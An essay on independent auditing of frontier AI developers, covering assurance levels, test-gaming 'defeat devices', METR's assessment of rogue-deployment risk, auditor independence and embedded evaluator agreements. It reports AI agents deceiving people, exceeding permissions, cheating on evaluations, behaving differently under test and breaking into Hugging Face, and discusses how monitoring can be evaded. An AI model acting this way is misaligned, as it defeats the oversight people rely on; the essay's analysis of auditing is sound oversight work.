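Suppose a company claims that its AI coding agents can't change its live systems without a person's approval. To make this claim checkable, the auditor and the company first agree in a contract which agents and systems are in scope, which standard applies, and what would count as enough evidence. Brundage and colleagues recommend fixing the measures and the criteria for success before anyone sees results, so that nobody can adjust them later to suit the findings. They also want the auditor to be free to widen the inquiry, because some problems only become visible once work starts.

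OpenAI's November 2026 agreement with Apollo Research gives examples of checkable claims. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four that Apollo will assess: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behavior, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. Testing a public product could not settle the claim about internal use, because the evidence is in OpenAI's own records.

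For the coding agents, the auditor would next need access to the logs of what the agents changed, the approval records and the settings of the approval software, as well as time with the engineers. Companies have legitimate reasons to be careful with such material, but other industries have found ways to share it. In a merger, for example, a "clean team" may read a rival's confidential files if its members stay out of certain business decisions. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should draw an unfavorable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

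The auditor then gathers evidence, usually from a sample, and who picks the sample matters a great deal. Suppose 2% of the agents' changes went through without approval. If the auditor picks 50 changes at random, there is a 36% chance that all 50 were approved (0.98^50 ≈ 0.36). With 150 changes, the chance falls to about 5%. If the company picks the changes, even a large sample may contain no unapproved ones.

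The auditor tests the claim by trying to prove it wrong. They might rerun the company's evaluation to see if the result is the same, or give an agent a task it can finish only by skipping approval. They might also ask several engineers separately what they do when the approval system is down and a customer is waiting, because practice often differs from written policy in cases like these.

Before the report is final, the company can correct factual errors, such as the auditor mistaking a test server for a live one. But the company can also use this stage to bargain over the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues would limit that by allowing company input only at set points and keeping a record of its objections.

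The report should state what the auditor examined, what was left out and why, how confident the auditor is, and the reasoning behind each conclusion. The company's board would receive the full report, and the public would receive a summary or a redacted version. Redaction can withhold important evidence from readers. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 and concluded that AI development there was moving roughly twice as fast as in previous years. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence on the grounds that it was proprietary and could help competitors. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's own disclosure of the redaction. Readers are better off than if they had only Anthropic's word, but they can't check METR's reasoning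 against the redacted evidence.

Finally, the auditor has to withdraw a conclusion when it stops being true. If the company gives its agents a new tool a month later, the finding about approvals may no longer apply. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each conclusion should list the conditions it depends on and lapse when those conditions change. Slow-moving matters such as decision-making might need a thorough review once or twice a year, a new release or a serious incident would trigger its own review, and software would continuously monitor the settings that change fastest. There is no agreement yet on how large a change has to be before the auditor must look again.

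### The four AI Assurance Levels

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report on very different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it did not, and it redacted nothing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out of the 11-week investigation, which used extensive non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anyone could truthfully describe both sections as "independently reviewed by METR", although the second review gives a reader much more evidence.

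Brundage and colleagues propose the AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make such differences visible. Each level describes how much confidence an audit supports:

| Level | Time span | Access | Reliance on company statements | What a reader may conclude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, used from outside with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Heavy; the auditor takes them largely at face value | The auditor found no glaring problem in this system. The result reveals little about the rest of the company |
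| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the internal workings of key systems; samples of training logs; decision records; interviews across several teams | Moderate; documents guide the work, but conclusions rest mainly on direct evidence | In the areas sampled, the company did what it claimed, assuming it was not actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full; any process or decision; continuous monitoring | Low; the auditor has verified every important part of the safety case | The conclusion is very likely true of the company as a whole, though sophisticated deception remains possible |
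| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of that, plus inspection of hardware, tamper-evident records and short-notice visits by several separate teams | Almost none | The conclusion holds even if the company is trying hard to cheat, short of a completely new method of evasion |

The levels measure confidence in a finding, not how safe the company is. An auditor could in principle establish with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible. At the lowest level, AAL-1, a typical conclusion would be that three weeks of external testing found no evidence that a system can reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. That is useful to know, but the company could be running a more dangerous system that the audit didn't cover.

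In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues called AAL-1 the peak of current practice and expected AAL-2 to become possible by the middle of the year. They considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, for both technical and organizational reasons. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if significant investment began soon, but marked both dates as uncertain. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic seem closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1, at least in time and access, although METR concentrated on one risk.

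Audits cost more at higher levels. The paper's loose estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels. These are small amounts for a company that raises billions. A shortage of skilled people may limit audits more than cost does, because an auditor needs to know about AI evaluation, computer security, corporate governance and often biology.

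AVERI, the think tank that Brundage founded, wants AAL-1 to be the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 the near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. The paper also calls for accredited auditors, a body to inspect their work, research to make the higher levels possible, and demand from insurers and government buyers so that audits do not depend on goodwill. Its authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, who know the practical obstacles well but whose organizations would become more important if the plan succeeded.

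### When a company deceives its auditor

The two lower levels can catch mistakes and sloppiness but are unlikely to catch fraud. Volkswagen's emissions tests show why. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) describes how software in the company's diesel cars recognized when a car was on a laboratory test stand and adjusted the engine to emit less. On the road, the same cars polluted far more. Repeating the test would not have exposed the fraud, because the instruments were accurately measuring an engine that ran cleaner during tests.

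Researchers at West Virginia University found the problem by measuring emissions on the road, and the US Environmental Protection Agency began enforcement in 2015. Ferrara lists three elements of what regulators call a defeat device: something that detects the test, a hidden change of behavior, and a gap between test results and ordinary use.

An AI company can create the same gap in several ways. The simplest is to submit one model for testing and release another. In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, a public leaderboard, where it briefly ranked second. Meta released a different version to the public. LMArena concluded that Meta had interpreted its policy differently from what LMArena expected, not that Meta had been deceitful, but anyone who chose the public model because of the ranking was relying on a test of a different model. At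 AAL-2, auditors would guard against this by comparing statistical signatures of the model they tested and the one in use. Brundage and colleagues caution that there has been little research on whether similar methods can reliably detect other changes, such as new instructions to the model or different filters.

A model can also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use without anyone at the company intending it. Ferrara argues that evaluation awareness can arise from training alone and act as a defeat device. A company could then pass on misleading results in good faith. As with the road test, the remedy would be for auditors to compare the model's behavior in their tests with records of its ordinary use inside the company.

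Hiding a whole system from the auditor is harder to guard against, because the auditor has nothing to compare. One proposed answer is compute accounting, which means tracking what a company's chips were doing. A company with 100,000 AI chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month (100,000 × 24 × 30). If the auditor can match 97% of that time to known work, about 2.2 million chip-hours remain unexplained, which may be repairs and idle time. The auditor can rule out a secret training run that needed 20 million chip-hours, but not one that needed 2 million. Better records would shrink the largest run that could stay hidden, but never to zero. Some dangerous acts also need hardly any computing, such as an employee switching off a safety feature or carrying a copy of a model out of the building on a USB stick.

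Company insiders may therefore be as useful as technology. Brundage and colleagues suggest bounties for employees who report hidden systems or missing records. The history of financial auditing also supports using sources that the company doesn't control. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) recounts that auditors examined the German payments company Wirecard several times without discovering that its business was a fraud, and that investigative journalists eventually exposed it. Like the researchers who tested Volkswagens on the road, the journalists had evidence that the company had not selected for them.

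### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published on May 19, 2026, is the most complete outside assessment across several companies so far. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments.

METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. The question concerns internal deployment, so testing models at public release would be a poor way to answer it. From February 16 to March 16, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their unedited written reasoning. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going.

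METR organized the evidence under means, motive and opportunity. An agent needs all three to succeed, so a firm constraint on any one would limit the risk. These headings closely match the three claims in a typical safety case.

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researchers judged whether agents had the means for a rogue deployment by testing their abilities on six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. They also drew on the companies' accounts of how they used agents. Agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an opponent, all of which a large rogue deployment would need.

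To assess motive, METR relied more on actual incidents than on benchmarks of behavior or staged demonstrations, which it gave little weight. Some incidents came from public documents, some from private company reports and some from METR's own tests. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. "Motive" is therefore a slightly odd word for the finding, because the agents had shown that they would break rules to complete a task, which might lead to a rogue deployment, but not that they wanted one.

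On opportunity, METR found that the companies' monitoring caught a lot of harmful behavior but varied in quality and could be evaded. The most advanced models still had to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, so monitoring that reasoning was likely to work.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR said "plausibly" because it was assessing what the agents could have done. The limits on robustness are reassuring, but they depend on the company noticing something and responding forcefully.

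The agreements with the companies explain a good deal about how far a reader can rely on the result:

| Decision | Who controlled it |
| --- | --- |
| Whether a company stayed in the exercise | The company, which could leave silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information |
| Which of a company's secrets appeared in public | The company, which could redact them or make them anonymous |
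| Whether readers learned of a redaction | METR, which disclosed it explicitly only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk |
| What METR concluded, and whether it published | METR; the companies saw a draft a week earlier and could comment but not veto |

This improved on earlier arrangements, in which METR had to submit certain reports to companies for approval. METR is also unusually candid about the pilot's limits. It says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main question, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR says it made these choices partly because it needs good working relationships with the companies. It still stands by its conclusions and reports no important redactions beyond those it disclosed.

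Companies' option to leave without explanation could matter more than the redactions. If a company with alarming results had left this way, the remaining companies might look better than the industry as a whole. There is no sign that this happened, but under these terms a reader would have struggled to tell.

The exercise covered internal systems at four companies, which goes well beyond AAL-1. But it was limited to a single month and one kind of risk, and much of the evidence came from the companies' own answers. METR did not set out to assess theft, misuse by customers or harm to vulnerable users. The report may well be the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk to date, as METR described it in an update for its supporters, and still leave most of what a company does unexamined.

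The result was also somewhat dated by the time it was published, 64 days after the assessment window closed. METR expected robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, and it tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. METR considers regular assessments like this more promising than checking each model on release, which seems right for risks inside a company. However, they would have to be frequent for readers to learn about current risks.

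### How much an auditor should see

AI companies have tended to describe a narrower role for outsiders. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier AI developers, lists three uses for outside assessors. They can confirm a company's work by rerunning its tests or reviewing its methods and reasoning. They can check whether different methods, including deliberate attempts to defeat the safeguards, support the same conclusions. They can also supply expertise the company lacks, such as a biologist's knowledge of which laboratory steps are hard.

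The Forum thinks all of this adds to internal safety work rather than replacing it. Assessors should receive only the information they need, and companies should protect training data and the model's weights, the numbers someone would have to steal to run a copy. For a model far below any dangerous threshold, a targeted check of the company's own work may be enough.

It is reasonable to be cautious about giving auditors access. Each additional person who can reach a model's weights gives thieves another possible way to steal them, and an auditor who works with several companies might pass secrets from one to another. Few organizations have the skill and security to do this work, and giving unlimited access to an assessor with poor security could create more risk than the audit removes.

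But "the minimum necessary" is a workable rule only if people know in advance what they are looking for. An assessor checking whether a filter blocks a certain request needs the model and the filter, but nobody can say beforehand which files will show whether the company has overlooked something important. The Forum concedes part of this point in its own account of document reviews, where it says that documents describe how safeguards are supposed to work and may not show how they operate in practice.

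*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI governance research organization GovAI, argues that evaluators need deeper access because the risks depend on how developers use and govern their models internally, which outside testing before release mostly misses. It recommends employee-like access covering at least three areas: how a company monitors its internal agents, what it permits them to do, and whether the models behave as intended. Assessment would be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for raising urgent concerns. GovAI also argues that evaluators working inside the company can follow its security controls, so sensitive material need not leave.

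The two positions differ partly because they serve different customers. The Forum's approach suits a developer that wants help with its own safety work. It is less useful to someone who doubts the developer, since the developer still decides which questions to ask and what to show. Some companies have since moved toward the other view. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the goal that evaluators understand a company's systems as well as the company does, which would require far more than the minimum.

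### Auditing without an agreed standard

Even an auditor with full access needs a standard to judge a company against, and people have not agreed on what frontier AI companies ought to do. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) proposed giving outside auditors privileged, secure access to private information so that they could check developers' claims. It also noted that nobody had established techniques or best practices for auditing AI. Almost six years later, Brundage and colleagues found no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed set of criteria for frontier systems. Existing laws mostly require companies to have safety policies but don't set a level of safety those policies must achieve.

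Auditors therefore often check whether a company follows its own rules. Suppose one company promises to let its agents run unsupervised for at most an hour, and another sets the limit at a week. An auditor can confirm that both keep their promises, and both will pass, though the second company is probably taking the greater risk. Neither audit can establish whether an hour or a week is too long.

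METR faced the same difficulty. It could conclude that small rogue deployments were plausible and highly robust ones were not, but there was no standard for deciding whether companies should accept this, slow down or stop. Even a standard written by the company itself can be open to dispute. METR thought that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold that Anthropic had written, and Anthropic disagreed. Outside review was useful because it revealed this disagreement, but there was no independent party to settle it.

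Writing a standard quickly would also cause problems. Companies will aim to satisfy rigid criteria and may neglect risks the criteria omit, while loose criteria let them look for an auditor who interprets them leniently. Standards in other industries usually take years to revise, but AI systems can change substantially in months.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature given the state of the science. Companies do not make standardized safety claims that someone could cleanly prove or disprove, and there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. She argues that standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgment. On this view, redacting a report does lasting damage because other researchers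 lose the evidence they would need to develop a better standard.

Her argument applies most strongly to the largest questions, such as whether a company will keep control of its future systems. Many smaller questions already have factual answers. Without a theory of acceptable risk, an auditor can still find out whether a monitor was running, whether staff followed the release procedure and whether the company left incidents out of its records. It would be a mistake to delay these checks until there is a complete standard. For the larger questions, Brundage and colleagues point to proposals that governments set the level of risk companies must stay below and let private bodies work out how to achieve it. Auditors could then check companies against a standard the companies did not write.

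## Whether the auditors are independent of the companies

Without an agreed standard, auditors have to rely heavily on their own judgment, which can shift toward a client's preferences even if no one falsifies a result. An auditor might call a risk "low" instead of "moderate", or drop a test that seems likely to cause an argument. Readers therefore need to know who chose the auditor, who paid, and who could change the report.

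### How honest auditors become biased

Auditors can depend on a company for fees, access, approval of their staff, permission to publish, and future jobs, and they may have worked for it before. An auditor can be independent in one of these respects but not in another. METR refuses payment for its risk assessments, but it can't examine an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access.

Fees bias results partly because the company that pays also chooses the auditor, and this can happen even when every auditor is honest. Suppose five auditors independently estimate the chance that a company's safeguards will fail. The true figure is 10%, and their estimates follow a bell curve around it with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The lowest of the five estimates will average about 6.5%, which is 1.16 standard deviations below the true figure (10 − 1.16 × 3). If the company can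 guess which auditor is the most lenient and hires that one, the public gets an estimate that is, on average, about a third too low.

An auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to keep that company as a client. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) warn in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that many AI assessors are small and could come to rely on regular contracts from a single company. An assessor in that position may give the company the benefit of the doubt in close cases and sincerely think this is fair.

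The need for access to a company can also influence auditors, even without payment. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and OpenAI brought in researchers from METR and Redwood Research to investigate. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the researchers edited the structure, emphasis and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's feedback. They said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they also said that concern about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped their judgment calls. They deserve credit for disclosing this, which is unusually direct evidence that the need for future access can affect a report.

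This pressure is much weaker when anyone can download the model. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* marks METR's past assessments of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen as having no company involvement, and those of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as partnerships.

Companies have good reasons to want approval over an evaluator's staff, since they need to screen out thieves and people with ties to a rival. But the same power lets a company turn away whoever asks the hardest questions, and an evaluator who expects a refusal may never propose that person. Outsiders would find it very hard to detect either.

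Company control over publication distorts the public record even when every report is accurate. If four of ten reviews are unfavorable and companies block two of those, readers see two unfavorable reviews out of eight, or 25% instead of 40%. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol. The published report described extensive cheating, so OpenAI did not suppress all bad news, but readers cannot know what METR would have written without the approval requirement.

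Evaluators may have worked for the company they assess or hope to work there later. Koivula and Tlaie note that former employees often have to wait before they can sell their shares, so an assessor who used to work there could profit if the company does well. Personal ties are harder to measure. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR answers that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, which rules out one kind of influence but doesn't address the objection to its relationships.

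### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on how much these incentives matter comes from audits of factory pollution. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different arrangement, which the researchers ran with the regulator.

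They randomly divided 473 plants into a treatment group of 233 and a control group of 240. The control plants went on choosing and paying their auditors. For the treatment plants, the experiment changed several things at once:

- The plants received randomly assigned auditors.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' readings, a practice known as back-checking.
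- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate when compared with the back-checks.

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter in the air, when 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. Auditors in the treatment group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked in both groups at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the treatment plants. The false reports were therefore not just the work of a few dishonest auditors whom the regulator could have removed.

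Average emissions from plants in the treatment group also fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the control group, with the largest reductions among the dirtiest plants. The experiment did not change the pollution limits, so plant operators evidently cut emissions because they expected more trouble from the regulator once bad readings were likely to reach it.

The treatment combined several changes, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. Random assignment might have achieved little without back-checks, for example. Gujarat also had three things that frontier AI lacks: a quantity that two people can measure in the same way, a legal limit, and a regulator able to punish violations. Many of the false readings were probably fraudulent, and there is no evidence of similar fraud among AI evaluators, most of which are nonprofits with reputations to protect. The trial shows that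 changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can change both what they report and how companies behave, but it does not imply that AI evaluations are wrong as often as Gujarat's audits were.

### Financial auditing after Enron

Enron, an American energy company, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000. More than half was for consulting and other non-audit work, so a dispute over the accounts could have cost Andersen much more than the audit fee. Koivula and Tlaie write that Andersen ignored signs of fraud. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and Andersen collapsed the following year.

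Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and required the lead audit partner to change every five years. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects auditors' work. The main conflict of interest remains, because companies still choose and pay their auditors.

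Inspections seem to have helped. Some foreign governments refused to let the board inspect auditors in their countries, so Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors the board could inspect with those whose auditors it could not. The inspectable auditors more often warned that a client might not survive, and they reported more weaknesses in financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating their earnings. This is weaker evidence than a randomized trial, because countries that refuse inspections may differ in other ways, but all three results suggest that inspections improved audits.

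Audits are still far from reliable. The board's staff reported that in 46% of the audits they inspected in 2023, the auditor had given an opinion without enough evidence. The board tends to choose riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Job moves have also undermined the board's inspections. KPMG, one of the largest audit firms, hired people from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. In 2019 KPMG admitted this and paid a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating on training exams.

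### The promise of embedded evaluators

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give embedded evaluators employee-like access and called for them to publish key findings without the company's editorial control. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, quickly promised his company would do the same. Both companies then signed the White House accord, which does not specify how outside evaluation should work.

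Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as October 5, both companies still wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. One idea was to have company employees watch the evaluators work. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it did not seek approval rights over the full text of reports.

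Anthropic's first partner was Accenture, through its specialist AI business, Faculty. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Faculty would run alignment assessments, test safeguards and try to make models misbehave. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, although it thinks the money should eventually come from a common pool or governments.

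Accenture is also a major customer of Anthropic. It is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organizations published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). One of its conditions is that embedded evaluators have no other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies. Accenture does not seem to meet that condition.

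Anthropic argues that Accenture's experience of how businesses use AI will improve its evaluations. That may be true, but Andersen also knew Enron's business well and still approved its misleading accounts. There is no evidence that Faculty has softened any finding, but Accenture could lose its fee and a good relationship with an important supplier if it published something damaging.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is much more independent. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees received office space, company hardware and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly challenge these redactions without revealing the hidden material. METR also agreed to restrictions under which the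 six cannot share their work even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

METR's terms are the most generous of three levels that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio is at this level while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. Anthropic says it needs to build a working relationship with new evaluators before giving them more freedom. This is reasonable as a security measure, but evaluators may learn that cooperating earns them better access.

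Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. An important difference is that bank examiners work for the government, and the bank cannot choose or dismiss them. Even this independence does not guarantee strict supervision. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor reviewing the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's supervision at its request, found that its staff were often too deferential to the banks. People who spend months working inside a company may start to see problems the way its staff do.

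### OpenAI's four agreements

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire specializes in interpretability. Their terms differ a good deal from one another and from Anthropic's:

| Arrangement | Duration | Access | Contact with staff | Payment | Redaction and publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
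| Faculty at Anthropic | Investment planned over five years | Limited at first; employee-like access is the aim | Direct, in principle | Anthropic pays | Anthropic can approve reports by new evaluators |
| METR at Anthropic | Under way since October | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors, but without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | None | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public |
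| Apollo at OpenAI | Four months | Code, data, training records and intermediate models, within agreed questions, models and periods | Employees whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others | Unclear | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not merely because it is unfavorable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected behavior tests, past transcripts and safety case documents | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | None; OpenAI covers computing costs | Transluce controls the report, but OpenAI can request redactions and bar results on internal-only models |
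| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments planned; the first covers one training run | Intermediate models, logs and monitoring records from that run | Unclear | None | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unclear | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | Unclear | Some findings as the work continues |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish results about such models. Much of the case for embedding evaluators rests on the risks of internal deployment, so the public may learn nothing about the riskiest system that Transluce sees. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings and can act on them, but outsiders won't know what the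 committee was told.

Under an unusual rule quoted by thezvi, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that staff routinely ignore a certain alarm. If OpenAI refuses to confirm this and Apollo can't verify it from the logs, Apollo has to leave it out. It can still state that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumors and honest misunderstandings, but it makes interviews much less useful as evidence of informal practices that rarely appear in records.

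METR has more freedom than Apollo but a narrower scope. It will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions, and can set its own priorities there. Mother Jones found a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that this scope is "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. METR's other assessment would test whether OpenAI's monitors catch misbehavior.

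Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's. It will help OpenAI find and correct unwanted behavior during training, and thezvi doubts that this is independent assessment. He cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work could make OpenAI's models safer without giving the public much assurance.

### Whether this is employee-like access

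Critics argue that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that the assessors have very narrow access and that only two of the four organizations seem free to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who lacks prior approval contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

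Approved contacts can answer an evaluator's questions, but evaluators also need to hear about problems they haven't thought to ask about. An employee who has noticed such a problem may be reluctant to tell an evaluator if the company will learn of the conversation.

OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads the program, says OpenAI is sharing some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they are the most important for the claims under review.

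OpenAI is right that standards are lacking, and its agreements go well beyond the old practice of testing a finished model for a few days. In an earlier pilot, METR and Redwood found flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI says it has since fixed them, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes when CNA reported them. But Altman promised access, and OpenAI could have provided it without an industry standard. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, which asks for much less.

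The evaluators had also wanted more than the pilot gives them. About six weeks before the announcement, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that meaningful testing requires employee-level access. A day later, Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedded evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions. Apollo now describes its pilot as an ambitious first step toward broader rights, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

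Accepting these terms may still be sensible, because Apollo will learn much more than it could from outside, and OpenAI might choose a less demanding evaluator if Apollo refused. But if every evaluator reasons this way, OpenAI never has to offer better terms. Transluce and OpenAI plan a more complete assessment in early 2027. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Transluce also plans to study how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model is ready for release.

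For now, the evaluators' main protection is their right to describe the limits of their work. Transluce will publish what access it requested, which requests OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo will list questions it could not assess. These disclosures help readers tell whether Apollo found no evidence or could not look for it. The disclosures are less useful when the evaluators never knew the evidence existed, because they would not have requested it and would have no refusal to report.

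### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October, while OpenAI was still negotiating with evaluators, it fired three employees who worked on safety. OpenAI said they had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information (CNBC, 2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI fired them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

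Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed the two men's account, saying it remained committed to embedding assessors and was finalizing contracts with them. After the November announcement, Korbak called Altman's promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

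The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. The two accounts partly overlap, since employees could break a confidentiality rule by telling evaluators something they considered important. Companies need to be able to enforce such rules, because otherwise anyone could leak their models or customer data and call it safety work. Whether the dismissals were fair depends on what the employees shared, whether they had permission and how OpenAI had treated similar cases, and no independent party has published findings on these questions.

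The effect on evaluators may be much the same whatever the answer, because many remaining employees will say less if they are unsure what they can safely tell an outsider. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter asks for candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff and for evaluators to be protected from retaliation. Employees would need similar protection to speak candidly.

### Remedies and their costs

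The simplest way to end auditors' dependence on company fees is to stop companies from paying them directly. Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI to a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and set the criteria for qualifying as an assessor. Each leading company would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million, based on the capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion that Koivula and Tlaie used.

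These sums are small for the companies. At the rough prices Brundage and colleagues give, $10 million would pay for at most ten audits at AAL-2, the second of their four assurance levels. The harder problem is who controls the fund. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, provide the initial money. If the companies could reduce their contributions after a harsh report, assessors would still depend on them, but as a group instead of individually. A compulsory levy would avoid this but would need a law.

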